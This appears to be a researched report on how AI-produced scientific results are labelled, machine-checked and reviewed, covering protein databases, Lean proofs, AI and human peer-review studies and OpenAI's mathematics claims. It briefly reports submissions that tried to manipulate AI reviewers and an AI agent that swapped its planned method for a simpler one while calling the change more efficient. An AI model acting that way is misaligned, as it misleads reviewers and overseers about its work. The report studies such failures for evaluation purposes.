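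UniProt also divides whole entries into two sections. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section, has roughly 570,000 entries whose annotations curators have written or checked, using published papers and their own sequence analysis. Software annotates TrEMBL, the unreviewed section, which is several hundred times larger. A reviewed entry can still describe a protein that nobody has tested, as long as a curator has examined the inference. Readers have to open the evidence tag next to a statement to find out whether it comes from an experiment.

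An imaginary protein from a soil bacterium, protein Q, shows how the labels change.

| What happens | What the databases record | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds Q's gene in a newly sequenced genome. | A TrEMBL entry named "Uncharacterized protein" | Q probably exists. Nobody knows what it does. |
| Q's sequence matches the pattern of an enzyme family. | "Hydrolase activity", IEA | A general rule fits Q, and nobody has looked at this case. |
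| AlphaFold predicts Q's shape. | An entry in the AlphaFold database | The shape is a prediction, and some parts are more reliable than others. |
| A curator compares Q with a well-studied relative. | "Chitinase activity", ISS, with the relative's identifier. Q moves to Swiss-Prot. | An expert finds the function likely, but it is still untested. |
| A laboratory purifies Q and sees it cut chitin. | "Chitinase activity", IDA, with a reference to the paper | One experiment supports the function. |
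| Crystallographers measure Q's shape. | An entry in the PDB | The shape comes from measurement. |

If the laboratory had found no activity, a curator could have recorded that too, since the Gene Ontology allows annotations that a protein does *not* have a given function. The codes are less helpful for judging replication, because IDA means the same after one experiment as after ten. The reader has to count the papers and check whether different laboratories wrote them.

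Names are harder to label than functions. In 2022 UniProt began using ProtNLM, a Google language model that generates a protein's name from its sequence, on unreviewed entries previously called "Uncharacterized protein". The entry identifies the model as the source. Suppose ProtNLM had named Q "Chitinase" before the curator got to it. The name might well have been right, and it would have given biologists somewhere to start. But it would also have looked exactly like the name of an enzyme studied for 50 years, and people copy the name more than any other part of an entry.

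### When people copy the data and lose the label

The main objection to releasing predictions in bulk is that the data are meant to be copied, and a label stops protecting readers once a copy omits it. For example, someone might enter protein Q in a spreadsheet as a chitinase and leave out the evidence code. Another program might then find a protein similar to Q and assign it the same function. After a few such steps, a whole family of proteins may be listed with a function that no laboratory has tested, and readers cannot tell this from the latest entry.

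A confidence score can be misread even when it is copied along with the prediction. AlphaFold files store confidence in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, which, unlike confidence, rises as an atom's position becomes less certain. A program that reads the file as experimental will therefore colour the most reliable parts of the prediction as the most doubtful, and vice versa.

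Supporters reply that the label can be part of the record in machine-readable form. ModelArchive's preferred format, ModelCIF, stores the method, the source of the sequence and the confidence estimates in the same file as the coordinates, so a program can check whether the information is complete. Curators who use ISS record the identifier of the relative they relied on, and that relative should itself have experimental evidence. Someone can then trace the inference back to an experiment and correct the inference if the experiment turns out to be wrong.

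Stable identifiers also help laboratories check old copies. EMBL-EBI publishes a list of the entries that version 6 added, removed or changed, and a laboratory that kept the identifiers can compare its copy with the list, if it remembers to. Links can still break easily, though. Since the same update, web addresses in the old format no longer lead straight to a model's page. The Rutgers workshop had asked for identifiers that never change.

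Storing scores and labels with each prediction works well when one database copies from another, if both keep the full record. The AlphaFold data's licence requires users to credit the source but not to pass on the confidence values. Scores and labels stored in a file also don't automatically carry over to a screenshot in a talk or a sentence in a press release.

Provenance is also becoming harder to state briefly. Since October 2026 the AlphaFold Database has displayed notes, extracted from scientific papers by a language-processing model, on individual positions in a protein. The observation behind each note comes from an experiment, but an AI system found it in the text and the website shows it on a predicted structure. A single label reading "experimental" or "predicted" would mislead some readers. A full record can list all three steps, but few people will read it.

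### Which outputs suit bulk release

Predicted protein structures suit bulk release unusually well. Each has a score, and all share the same format, so a user who has learned to read one entry can read the rest. Experimenters also keep publishing new structures that the model has not seen. A publisher can test the scores against a few thousand of these and infer how reliable the scores are for the millions of proteins that nobody will measure. That inference holds only if the tested proteins resemble the others, which was the difficulty with the complexes.

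Predicted protein functions meet these conditions less well, because laboratory tests are slower and a protein can have several functions. Catalogues of predicted crystals, such as DeepMind's GNoME, list materials in a uniform format with a calculated stability for each, but a laboratory has to make a crystal before testing it.

Bulk release with scores and labels fails for one-off claims in prose. A hundred AI-written manuscripts make a hundred different claims with different methods, so a reader who finds errors in the first 50 learns little about the next one. Similarly, Robin's proposal that ripasudil might treat a form of blindness combined a guess about the disease, a choice of cells and a reading of the literature. No single score covers all of that, so somebody has to read the argument.

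The AlphaFold database takes roughly this approach to outside submissions. According to EMBL-EBI's *Getting help and providing feedback*, other groups can apply to add datasets but not single predictions. A dataset must use the same AlphaFold methods and have a coherent scientific theme, and the group must describe its quality and justify its inclusion.

Scores and labels don't prevent misuse, so publishers still need to decide separately whether a release could cause harm. DeepMind took advice on this before its release, and supporters of bulk release can ask every publisher to do the same without giving up anything important. One decision can cover the whole collection, though it may be hard to make honestly if only a few items among millions are dangerous.

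A prediction released in bulk can also become a single claim in prose. A table that ranks 50,000 compounds, with compound K at the top, suits bulk release if it explains the score and someone has tested a sample of the compounds. If a company then writes a press release about K, it is making a single claim, and the table's label no longer protects the reader.

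## The case for machine checking and open criticism instead of prior approval

Scores and labels are little help with a proof or a manuscript, because someone has to follow the argument. Opponents of prior approval don't think a reviewer has to do this for everything before release. Where a program can check a result, they trust the program more than a reader. They would publish everything else immediately and let anyone criticise it.

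### How a proof checker works

Lean treats a proof as an object that either fits a statement or doesn't. Take the statement "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true". In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p in the first place and a proof of q in the second. To prove "q and p", one takes the pair apart and puts it back together in the other order:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
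```

The part before `:=` names the theorem, states it, and labels the assumed proof of "p and q" as `h`. The part after `:=` is the new pair, made of the second half of `h` followed by the first. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because the first place needs a proof of q and `h.1` is a proof of p.

A small program called the kernel makes the final check. Real proofs can run to thousands of lines, and people usually build them with help from search programs or AI systems. Errors in those tools do no harm, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read and for another team to rewrite independently. Lean does let an author add new axioms or leave a gap in a proof, but a single command lists every assumption behind a theorem.

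This is a strong argument against requiring a human signature on the steps of a proof. A referee with a 100-page manuscript gets tired, trusts a famous author and skips the steps that look obvious. The kernel checks step 9,000 exactly as it checked the first, and anyone can run it again. (Whether the formal statement matches the claim that the author announced is a separate matter.)

Programmers have long relied on a weaker version of the same idea. They write tests that a program must pass, and an AI agent can then revise its code without supervision until it passes them all. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Suppose a function should find the median but always returns one item from the middle of the sorted list. It will pass every test on lists of odd length and usually be wrong on lists of even length. Tests also don't show that the code does what the paper describes.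 *SciCoQA* (2026) collects mismatches between papers and their code from reproducibility papers and GitHub reports.

### A person approves the assumptions and Lean checks the rest

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), the Moscow chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov propose bringing proof checking to the other sciences. An AI agent would turn a question into a mathematical model, list its assumptions and derive an answer in Lean. A person would then read the assumptions and the conclusion, and accept them or send them back.

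In one of their tasks, someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, all of them black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent must give the probability that the next ball is black. A short answer in ordinary language tends to leave out its assumptions that drawn balls stay out of the box and that the shares follow a particular distribution.

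The answer depends on the choice of distribution. A common choice is the beta-binomial, with parameters a and b. After ten black balls, it gives a chance of (a + 10)/(a + b + 10) that the next ball is black. If 0.1 is the spread of the boxes' actual contents, then a is 21.3 and b is 7.1, and the chance is about 82%. If 0.1 is the spread of the probabilities used to fill the boxes, then a is about 13.3 and b about 4.4, and the chance is about 84%. Lean would accept a correct proof of either result, so a person has to decide which reading fits the boxes.

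Medvedev and colleagues gave this task and three others to two agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. The other tasks were to estimate the fish in a simulated lake, to find the best moment to salt heating water, and to predict how fast coffee cools. Both agents got all four right, with proofs that Lean accepted. The proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, and the person had to read 16 to 97 of them, or roughly 6% to 23% of each proof.

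That is a useful saving, but the tasks are closer to textbook exercises than to research. The experiment also doesn't show how often a reviewer would approve an assumption that is plausible but wrong. The reviewer read the assumptions as Lean code, which few scientists can do, and Medvedev and colleagues accept that researchers would have to learn Lean or something like it. Their system also still requires prior approval by a person, though of a much shorter document.

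They also acknowledge that Lean checks what follows from given statements, whereas scientists mostly reason from observations to a theory, which no amount of data can formally prove. The argument becomes formal only once somebody assumes a probability model. Even a routine claim, such as "the treatment had no significant effect", has no single agreed mathematical form.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes the same concession and has a more modest aim. Ma's "blueprint" is a graph that accompanies a paper and links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, as mathematicians already do when they divide a long Lean project into small pieces. A reader can then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. The blueprint does not certify that the link is sound, and it is still a prototype.

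### Publishing first and judging afterwards

Most empirical work will therefore need critics, and the second argument is that they should review it after publication. Preprint servers already work this way. According to *AiraXiv* (2026), arXiv typically does a basic check of content and category before it releases a paper, and bioRxiv, medRxiv and ChemRxiv also publish before formal peer review. Readers don't have to wait for referees, and a specialist no editor would have thought to ask can point out a mistake.

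Supporters can add that prior approval would make readers wait for decisions that depend partly on luck. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees separately reviewed 10% of the submissions. They disagreed on whether to accept 23% of those papers. If papers had been accepted at random at the same rate, the committees would have disagreed on 35%.

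There is some evidence that volunteers do criticize published papers. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected real errors from PubPeer, where people comment anonymously on published papers. An automatic filter kept 25,378 cases in which a comment pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. But we can't tell from this how many flawed papers nobody examined, which matters most for a policy that relies on volunteers.

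Automatic review could help, because a program can read the papers that no volunteer chooses to review. *Scientific publication*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, predicts journals in which every manuscript gets a full AI review within minutes. Readers would add comments, and editors would help people find good papers instead of deciding which to publish. The post's author tried AI on one manuscript and was impressed, but still read the whole manuscript because AI cannot yet judge what is important.

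Fast machine checking is realistic. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI society AAAI produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 conference in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. These reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 47% of the reviewers and committee members who responded agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

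Jayaram and colleagues imagine a repository called "AIrXiv" that would still require prior approval, but from an AI agent, which would vet every paper before it was hosted. Papers that survived more rounds of criticism would get higher confidence ratings.

In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before it accepts them. Ma reports that it made the change because generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write.

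### Venues for AI-written papers

Open criticism works better if readers know that an AI system wrote the paper, but authors often hide this. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, removed the reason to hide it by requiring an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that authors also had to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages, from hypothesis to writing.

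The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, reviewed 79 papers with an average of at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48. Papers with at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. The organisers take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, though that 15% is only about seven papers.

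The AI reviewers disagreed widely, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.2. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. A separate program searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in more than half of the papers. Two papers contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

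Agents4Science shows that a venue can get authors to disclose in detail what work AI did. It is weak evidence against prior approval, since people still decided which papers to accept.

aiXiv, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, describe as a platform for human and AI scientists, goes further. Five language models vote on each submission, and three votes are enough for publication as "provisionally accepted". A paper moves up to "accepted" only after enough outside reviewers have assessed it, so one that attracts no reviewers stays provisional. The 2025 paper describes a development version with a waiting list.

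In a trial with ten AI-written papers, the models accepted one before revision and seven after it. An AI reviewer had suggested the revisions and AI models judged the result, so the improvement may partly reflect the kind of writing such models tend to rate highly. The individual votes also give reason for doubt, since DeepSeek V3 accepted all ten revised papers and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple majority vote of models may not be objective.

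### How well automatic reviewers find errors

Son and colleagues built the best-known early test, SPOT, from 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had admitted. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error, so a person would have had to check about 16 reports to find one match. The test counts any unlisted problem as a false alarm, which may be slightly unfair, although expert case studies suggested that the models rarely found real errors missing from the list.

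Newer systems do much better, at least on mathematics. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a manuscript into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, searches the web to check for invented references, and then combines the reports. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on the 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. It found 26, while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 with a single request. These figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1%, because the test used only a subset of SPOT's errors and the grading was different. The papers date from 2024 or later, so a 2026 model may have seen some of the corrections in training.

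Most other tests plant errors in real papers, so the testers know what a reviewer should find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) covers the most systems, comparing twelve reviewers, including the team's own, Skepthical. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports tests on psychology papers with planted errors and deleted sentences. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The lowest results of 2026 are in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which covers two older models that anyone can download.

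| Test | Errors | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors, ten fields | 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors, mathematics and computer science | 90% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors, astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted errors, machine learning | 81% |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors, psychology | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors, eight fields | 72% |
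| Alharbi | 145 planted errors, machine learning | 12% for the two models together, 22% when told to verify |

It is hard to judge a model from a single detection rate, because the rate also varies with the errors and the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of Jayaram's errors, 42% of Litvak's, and 12% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report. Longer instructions raised the astrophysics rate to 37%.

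Tools help only if the system uses them. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code access to arXiv, but it never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to fetch cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

Different models miss different errors, so combining them works well. All of Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure. No system flagged that the researchers might have measured something else and left it out, though a careful human reviewer might well do so.

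False alarms are harder to measure, and Litvak didn't measure them. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, they made up less than 10% of the comments for most systems. Complaints about mathematics were wrong much more often. Across the leading systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models did most of the judging in this study, with a human check on only one paper. Among authors who used Google's tool before submitting to two conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

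A checker that does well on planted errors can still do poorly on ordinary papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. When it ran all its checks on real papers, another AI system judged 60% of its top findings to be wrong, mostly because the checker had failed to find references that exist.

The best automatic reviewers are good enough to run on every manuscript, and their comments could appear online with it. They are not good enough to decide alone what is sound, so someone has to sort the real problems from the false alarms. They could also point out that a paper calls an untested compound a treatment, but they couldn't test whether the compound works.

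## How well human reviewers find errors in AI-produced research

Human review before publication protects readers only if the reviewer notices the errors. Researchers have repeatedly tested automatic reviewers on work with known errors, but nobody seems to have done the same with the experts who decide whether to release AI-produced research. Most of the available studies were designed to measure how good the AI systems are, and they provide only indirect evidence about reviewers.

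"Review" can also mean rereading the text, rerunning the analysis, or testing the prediction. Suppose a company's announcement of compound K, the imaginary drug candidate, contains one of these errors.

| Error | Rereading the text | Rerunning the analysis | Testing K in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headline calls K a treatment, though nobody has tested it. | Should reveal it | No help | No help with the wording |
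| The script sorted the compounds by the wrong column. | No help | Should reveal it | May show that K fails, but not why |
| The model is simply wrong about K. | Helps only if the chemistry looks implausible | No help, since the model gives the same answer again | Should reveal it |

A signature on its own doesn't say which of these jobs the reviewer did.

### Rereading the text

Sakana AI's workshop paper is the best-documented case because the team behind the system published two of the reviews alongside its own inspection of the paper and code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workshop's reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and that they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The reviewers therefore had reason to be wary.

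The paper tested whether adding a penalty during training would help a small neural network do arithmetic, such as 3+5, on combinations it had not seen before. It reported that the penalty didn't help. One reviewer called it a good paper and gave it a 7, but wanted a more intuitive explanation of the penalty and a test on another kind of network. Another gave it a 6, with a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

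Yamada and colleagues inspected the paper themselves and found a caption that misdescribed its figure and a claim that two networks performed about equally, although the plot showed one clearly ahead. Both errors were visible in the PDF, but the two published reviews and the team's summary of all three reviews mention neither. The reviewers mostly asked for additions to the paper.

Readers could not have detected another error from the paper alone. The paper described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the calculation, but the code applied it to the numbers that represent each input symbol. The reviewer who gave the 7 repeated the paper's description.

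The reviewers accepted only one of Sakana's three papers. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, similarly says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The reviewers also saw a favourable sample, because the team had picked three ideas from about forty, run each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each.

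Conference review provides only a limited check for errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. By their account, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in the duplicate-committee experiments.

Reviewers miss errors in human-written papers too. In a trial that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, medical reviewers on average missed most of the serious errors planted in the manuscripts they reviewed.

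Sometimes nobody seems to have read the text. In *The AI Scientist*, Bergstrom and West describe a published paper on surgery in infants in which a sentence breaks off into a chatbot's apology for having no patient data. The authors, reviewers and editor all let it through. The journal later retracted the paper because the authors had not obtained informed consent from patients. Bergstrom and West found the paper by searching for signs of chatbot use, so it isn't evidence of how common such lapses are. Scientific papers already have named authors who take responsibility for them, but in this case that did not make anyone read the text carefully.

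Experts who know the exact question can do much better. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a top conference.

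Both reviewers rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". He also recognised that earlier work had covered much of the same ground. Sign-off ought to stop errors like these, and finding them took deep knowledge of the field.

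The agent's own AI reviewer had raised many of the same problems, but it listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agent added caveats and carried on. The human experts mainly helped by identifying which flaws were fatal, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to release a result.

We can't determine from the study what share of the errors the experts found, because nobody had a complete list. The experts also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were bad, so an expert who rejected everything would have had the same record. Few laboratories have access to a reviewer who has spent months on the same unpublished question and will spend days on a review.

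### Rerunning the analysis

The most serious flaw in Sakana's paper was in the code, which let training examples reappear in the test set. A test of whether a network can handle new combinations has to use questions the network hasn't seen. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times using addition and multiplication, with 1,000 training examples and 200 test questions each time, and report that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

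The true overlap between test and training questions was probably almost total. The published code picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and one operator, so addition and multiplication give 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training draws all miss a particular expression is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

The 57% seems to come from counting each repeated test question once but still dividing by 200. On average, 200 draws from 162 expressions contain about 115 different ones, and 115/200 is 57.5%. If this is right, the people who found the problem understated it considerably.

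Either figure is bad for the paper, because a network that has already seen the test questions can score well by memorising the answers. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the penalty helps with new questions. Lu and colleagues say that one criterion for choosing the manuscripts was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so an earlier human check apparently missed this flaw. Even after finding it, the team judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop.

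People who watch an AI system work can see problems that it would leave out of a finished paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts, including one in which the agent was supposed to combine two published planning methods. The run hit its limits after only 1% of the training steps. The agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one and described the change as more efficient. The experimenters stopped three of the four attempts before they became papers.

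The fourth did, and it passed one human reviewer, three AI reviewers and a code audit at Agents4Science, the conference for papers with AI first authors. The human reviewer called it technically sound and rated it a borderline accept. People had edited the draft twice before submission, the second time to tone down overoptimistic claims. This is close to what supporters of sign-off want, though the paper doesn't measure how many excessive claims the editors found or missed.

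The best numbers on what experts find when they repeat the work come from Kosmos, an AI agent that analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They had to reproduce each result with their own analysis, or look for support in the literature themselves. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

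| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Experts who repeated the work behind the reports rejected about one in five statements, although every statement cited code or a paper. A reader who checked only that each statement had a citation would have found nothing wrong.

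Interpretations did worst, although with only 19 of them the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also describe an interpretation that went too far. Kosmos looked at chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the cells make these chemicals. Rerunning the code would give the same numbers, so catching the error takes a reviewer who knows what such data can't show.

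The study has weaknesses as a test of reviewers. Kosmos's developer ran it and chose the reports. When experts answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. When an expert's analysis gives a different result, the expert may be the one who made the mistake. Most importantly, the study measures how often the experts judged Kosmos wrong, and nobody planted errors to see how many the experts would miss. Still, repeating an analysis can change an important result, as it did with Robin's eye-drug data.

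Protein databases offer evidence on a larger scale. In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues compared the functions listed for well-understood enzyme families in several databases. They found far fewer wrong annotations in Swiss-Prot, which curators review, than in the unreviewed TrEMBL. Curators check entries against the evidence behind them. Some of the difference may arise because curators tend to work on well-studied proteins, which are easier to get right. The comparison also predates language models, but it is still a good reason to think that trained people with a narrow question and access to the evidence can keep errors out of a large collection.

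Ordinary researchers rarely check AI-written code this thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from researchers, most of them at American universities, who each described one recent task and how they judged the AI's output. About 53% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but may not reveal errors such as sorting compounds by the wrong column. The accounts come from memory and may leave out some checks. But if they are roughly right, requiring a second person to rerun the analysis would be a big change for most laboratories.

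### Testing the prediction

Experts can also misjudge an idea that has no visible error. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' opinions of an idea change once someone tries it. The study used 43 ideas for improving language models' answers by changing the instructions. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of them, and human experts wrote the other 19.

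Reviewers had already scored the written ideas in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher interested in its topic. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

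| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, experts clearly preferred the AI's. Afterwards, the human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, although the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures.

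The reviewers' comments explain part of this. People who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers who saw the results noticed that some methods barely beat a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run, or lacked a comparison with earlier work. In most cases, scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly related. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward than the other AI ideas.

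These results weaken the case for approval based on reading alone, at least when the question is whether something will work. The numbers can't be applied directly to drugs or materials, because the ideas all came from one narrow area, the AI model is now old, and the later reviewers judged a finished paper while the earlier ones judged a proposal. A chemist also has some physical theory to go on when judging whether a compound is plausible. But an expert who approves a prediction without a test is still making a forecast, and the experts in this study forecast poorly.

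Reviewers can sometimes test a claim with existing data instead of a new experiment. Kosmos proposed that certain neurons in ageing mice lose the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal off the cell surface, which would cause the brain's immune cells to remove those neurons. Mitchener and colleagues looked for the same pattern in another research group's data and found it, though the changes were smaller. They think a difference in measurement method probably contributed. This test could have contradicted Kosmos's proposal, so it provides stronger evidence than a careful reading of the report. However, it supports only the pattern of gene activity. Nobody had shown that immune cells remove these neurons for the proposed reason. The developer also chose which seven discoveries to present, so they can't be used to estimate Kosmos's overall success rate.

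Physical tests also need review, as the criticism of A-Lab shows, and they take far longer than reading. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewing a result took 52.5 minutes on average, and carrying out the idea took more than 100 times as long. Requiring such tests before release would go beyond requiring a reviewer's sign-off. For most predictions, the reviewer can only make sure that they are described as untested.

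### Deference to automated advice

A reviewer who is able to find an error may still miss it by trusting the AI. People in many fields rely too much on automated advice, especially when checking the answer takes a lot of effort, according to research that O'Brien and colleagues review. In experiments with AI decision aids, explanations could make people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right. Both findings are worrying for AI-produced research, which is hard to check and usually comes with a fluent explanation.

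Some evidence suggests that this affects researchers too. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI tool than in themselves, while experienced ones had more confidence in themselves. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in their own ability. If the same holds for sign-off, a reviewer's stated confidence in a result is weak evidence of how well they checked it.

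All of this evidence is indirect. The survey relies on self-reports and covers code rather than decisions about whether to publish a finding. People might also be too suspicious of AI-produced work, which would hold back sound results. The authors who did the grading in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew the papers were AI-produced, and we can't tell how they would have scored the same papers under a human name.

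Experiments have found that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. Kosmos's raters worked in a similar way, since they did not have its code to follow. A laboratory could do the same with a result like Robin's by asking the reviewer to analyse the bead counts before showing them the AI's figure. This may take a day for a claim that rests on a single dataset. It is hardly possible for a manuscript with 40 claims, so the reviewer would have to choose the few that matter most.

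### The missing trial

A randomised trial of sign-off would settle most of this. Researchers would collect AI-produced results, some sound and some with known errors, and ask experts whether to release each one, hold it back or change its wording. Some experts would get only the text, while others would also get the code, the data and enough time to use them. Some would record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

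The researchers would then count the errors each group caught, the sound results it blocked and the hours it spent. Counting the blocked results is essential because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The researchers could also tell only some of the experts that an AI system had produced the work, to see whether people are too trusting or too harsh.

Much of the material for the trial already exists. Sakana's paper has known flaws in both its text and its code, and experts have rejected 21 of Kosmos's statements, although someone would need to confirm those verdicts first. The cost of having reviewers read the material is not a serious obstacle, since Si and colleagues paid $50 per review, or about $9,000 for 181 reviews. Reviewers who rerun the analyses would need much more time, and the main reason to run the trial is to find out what they catch with that extra time.

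## Whether a checked proof still needs human review: mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Publishing without human approval should work best in mathematics, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced several batches of mathematical results from its models, at first without such checks and later with them. Mathematicians have complained loudly about the machine-checked results, but so far hardly anyone has said that a step was wrong.

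### Results without a machine check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, calls the post misleading, and Weil deleted it.

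Finding forgotten papers is useful, and Weil could have presented the results that way. A proof checker wouldn't have caught the mistake, since the old proofs may all have been correct, so someone needed to ask Bloom before posting.

The next test, First Proof, was harder to misreport because its solutions were private. A group of mathematicians published it in February 2026 as a set of ten research problems they had already solved. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* explains that keeping the solutions private stopped models from passing off published answers as new ones. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, it said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that five of them had a high chance of being correct. It had also been confident in its attempt at problem 2, but no longer was after reading the organisers'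 commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI staff thought a proof was probably correct, but outside experts showed within a week that it was wrong. Supporters of open criticism can fairly count this as a success. It helped that OpenAI had called the proofs "attempts" and that the organisers already knew the answers.

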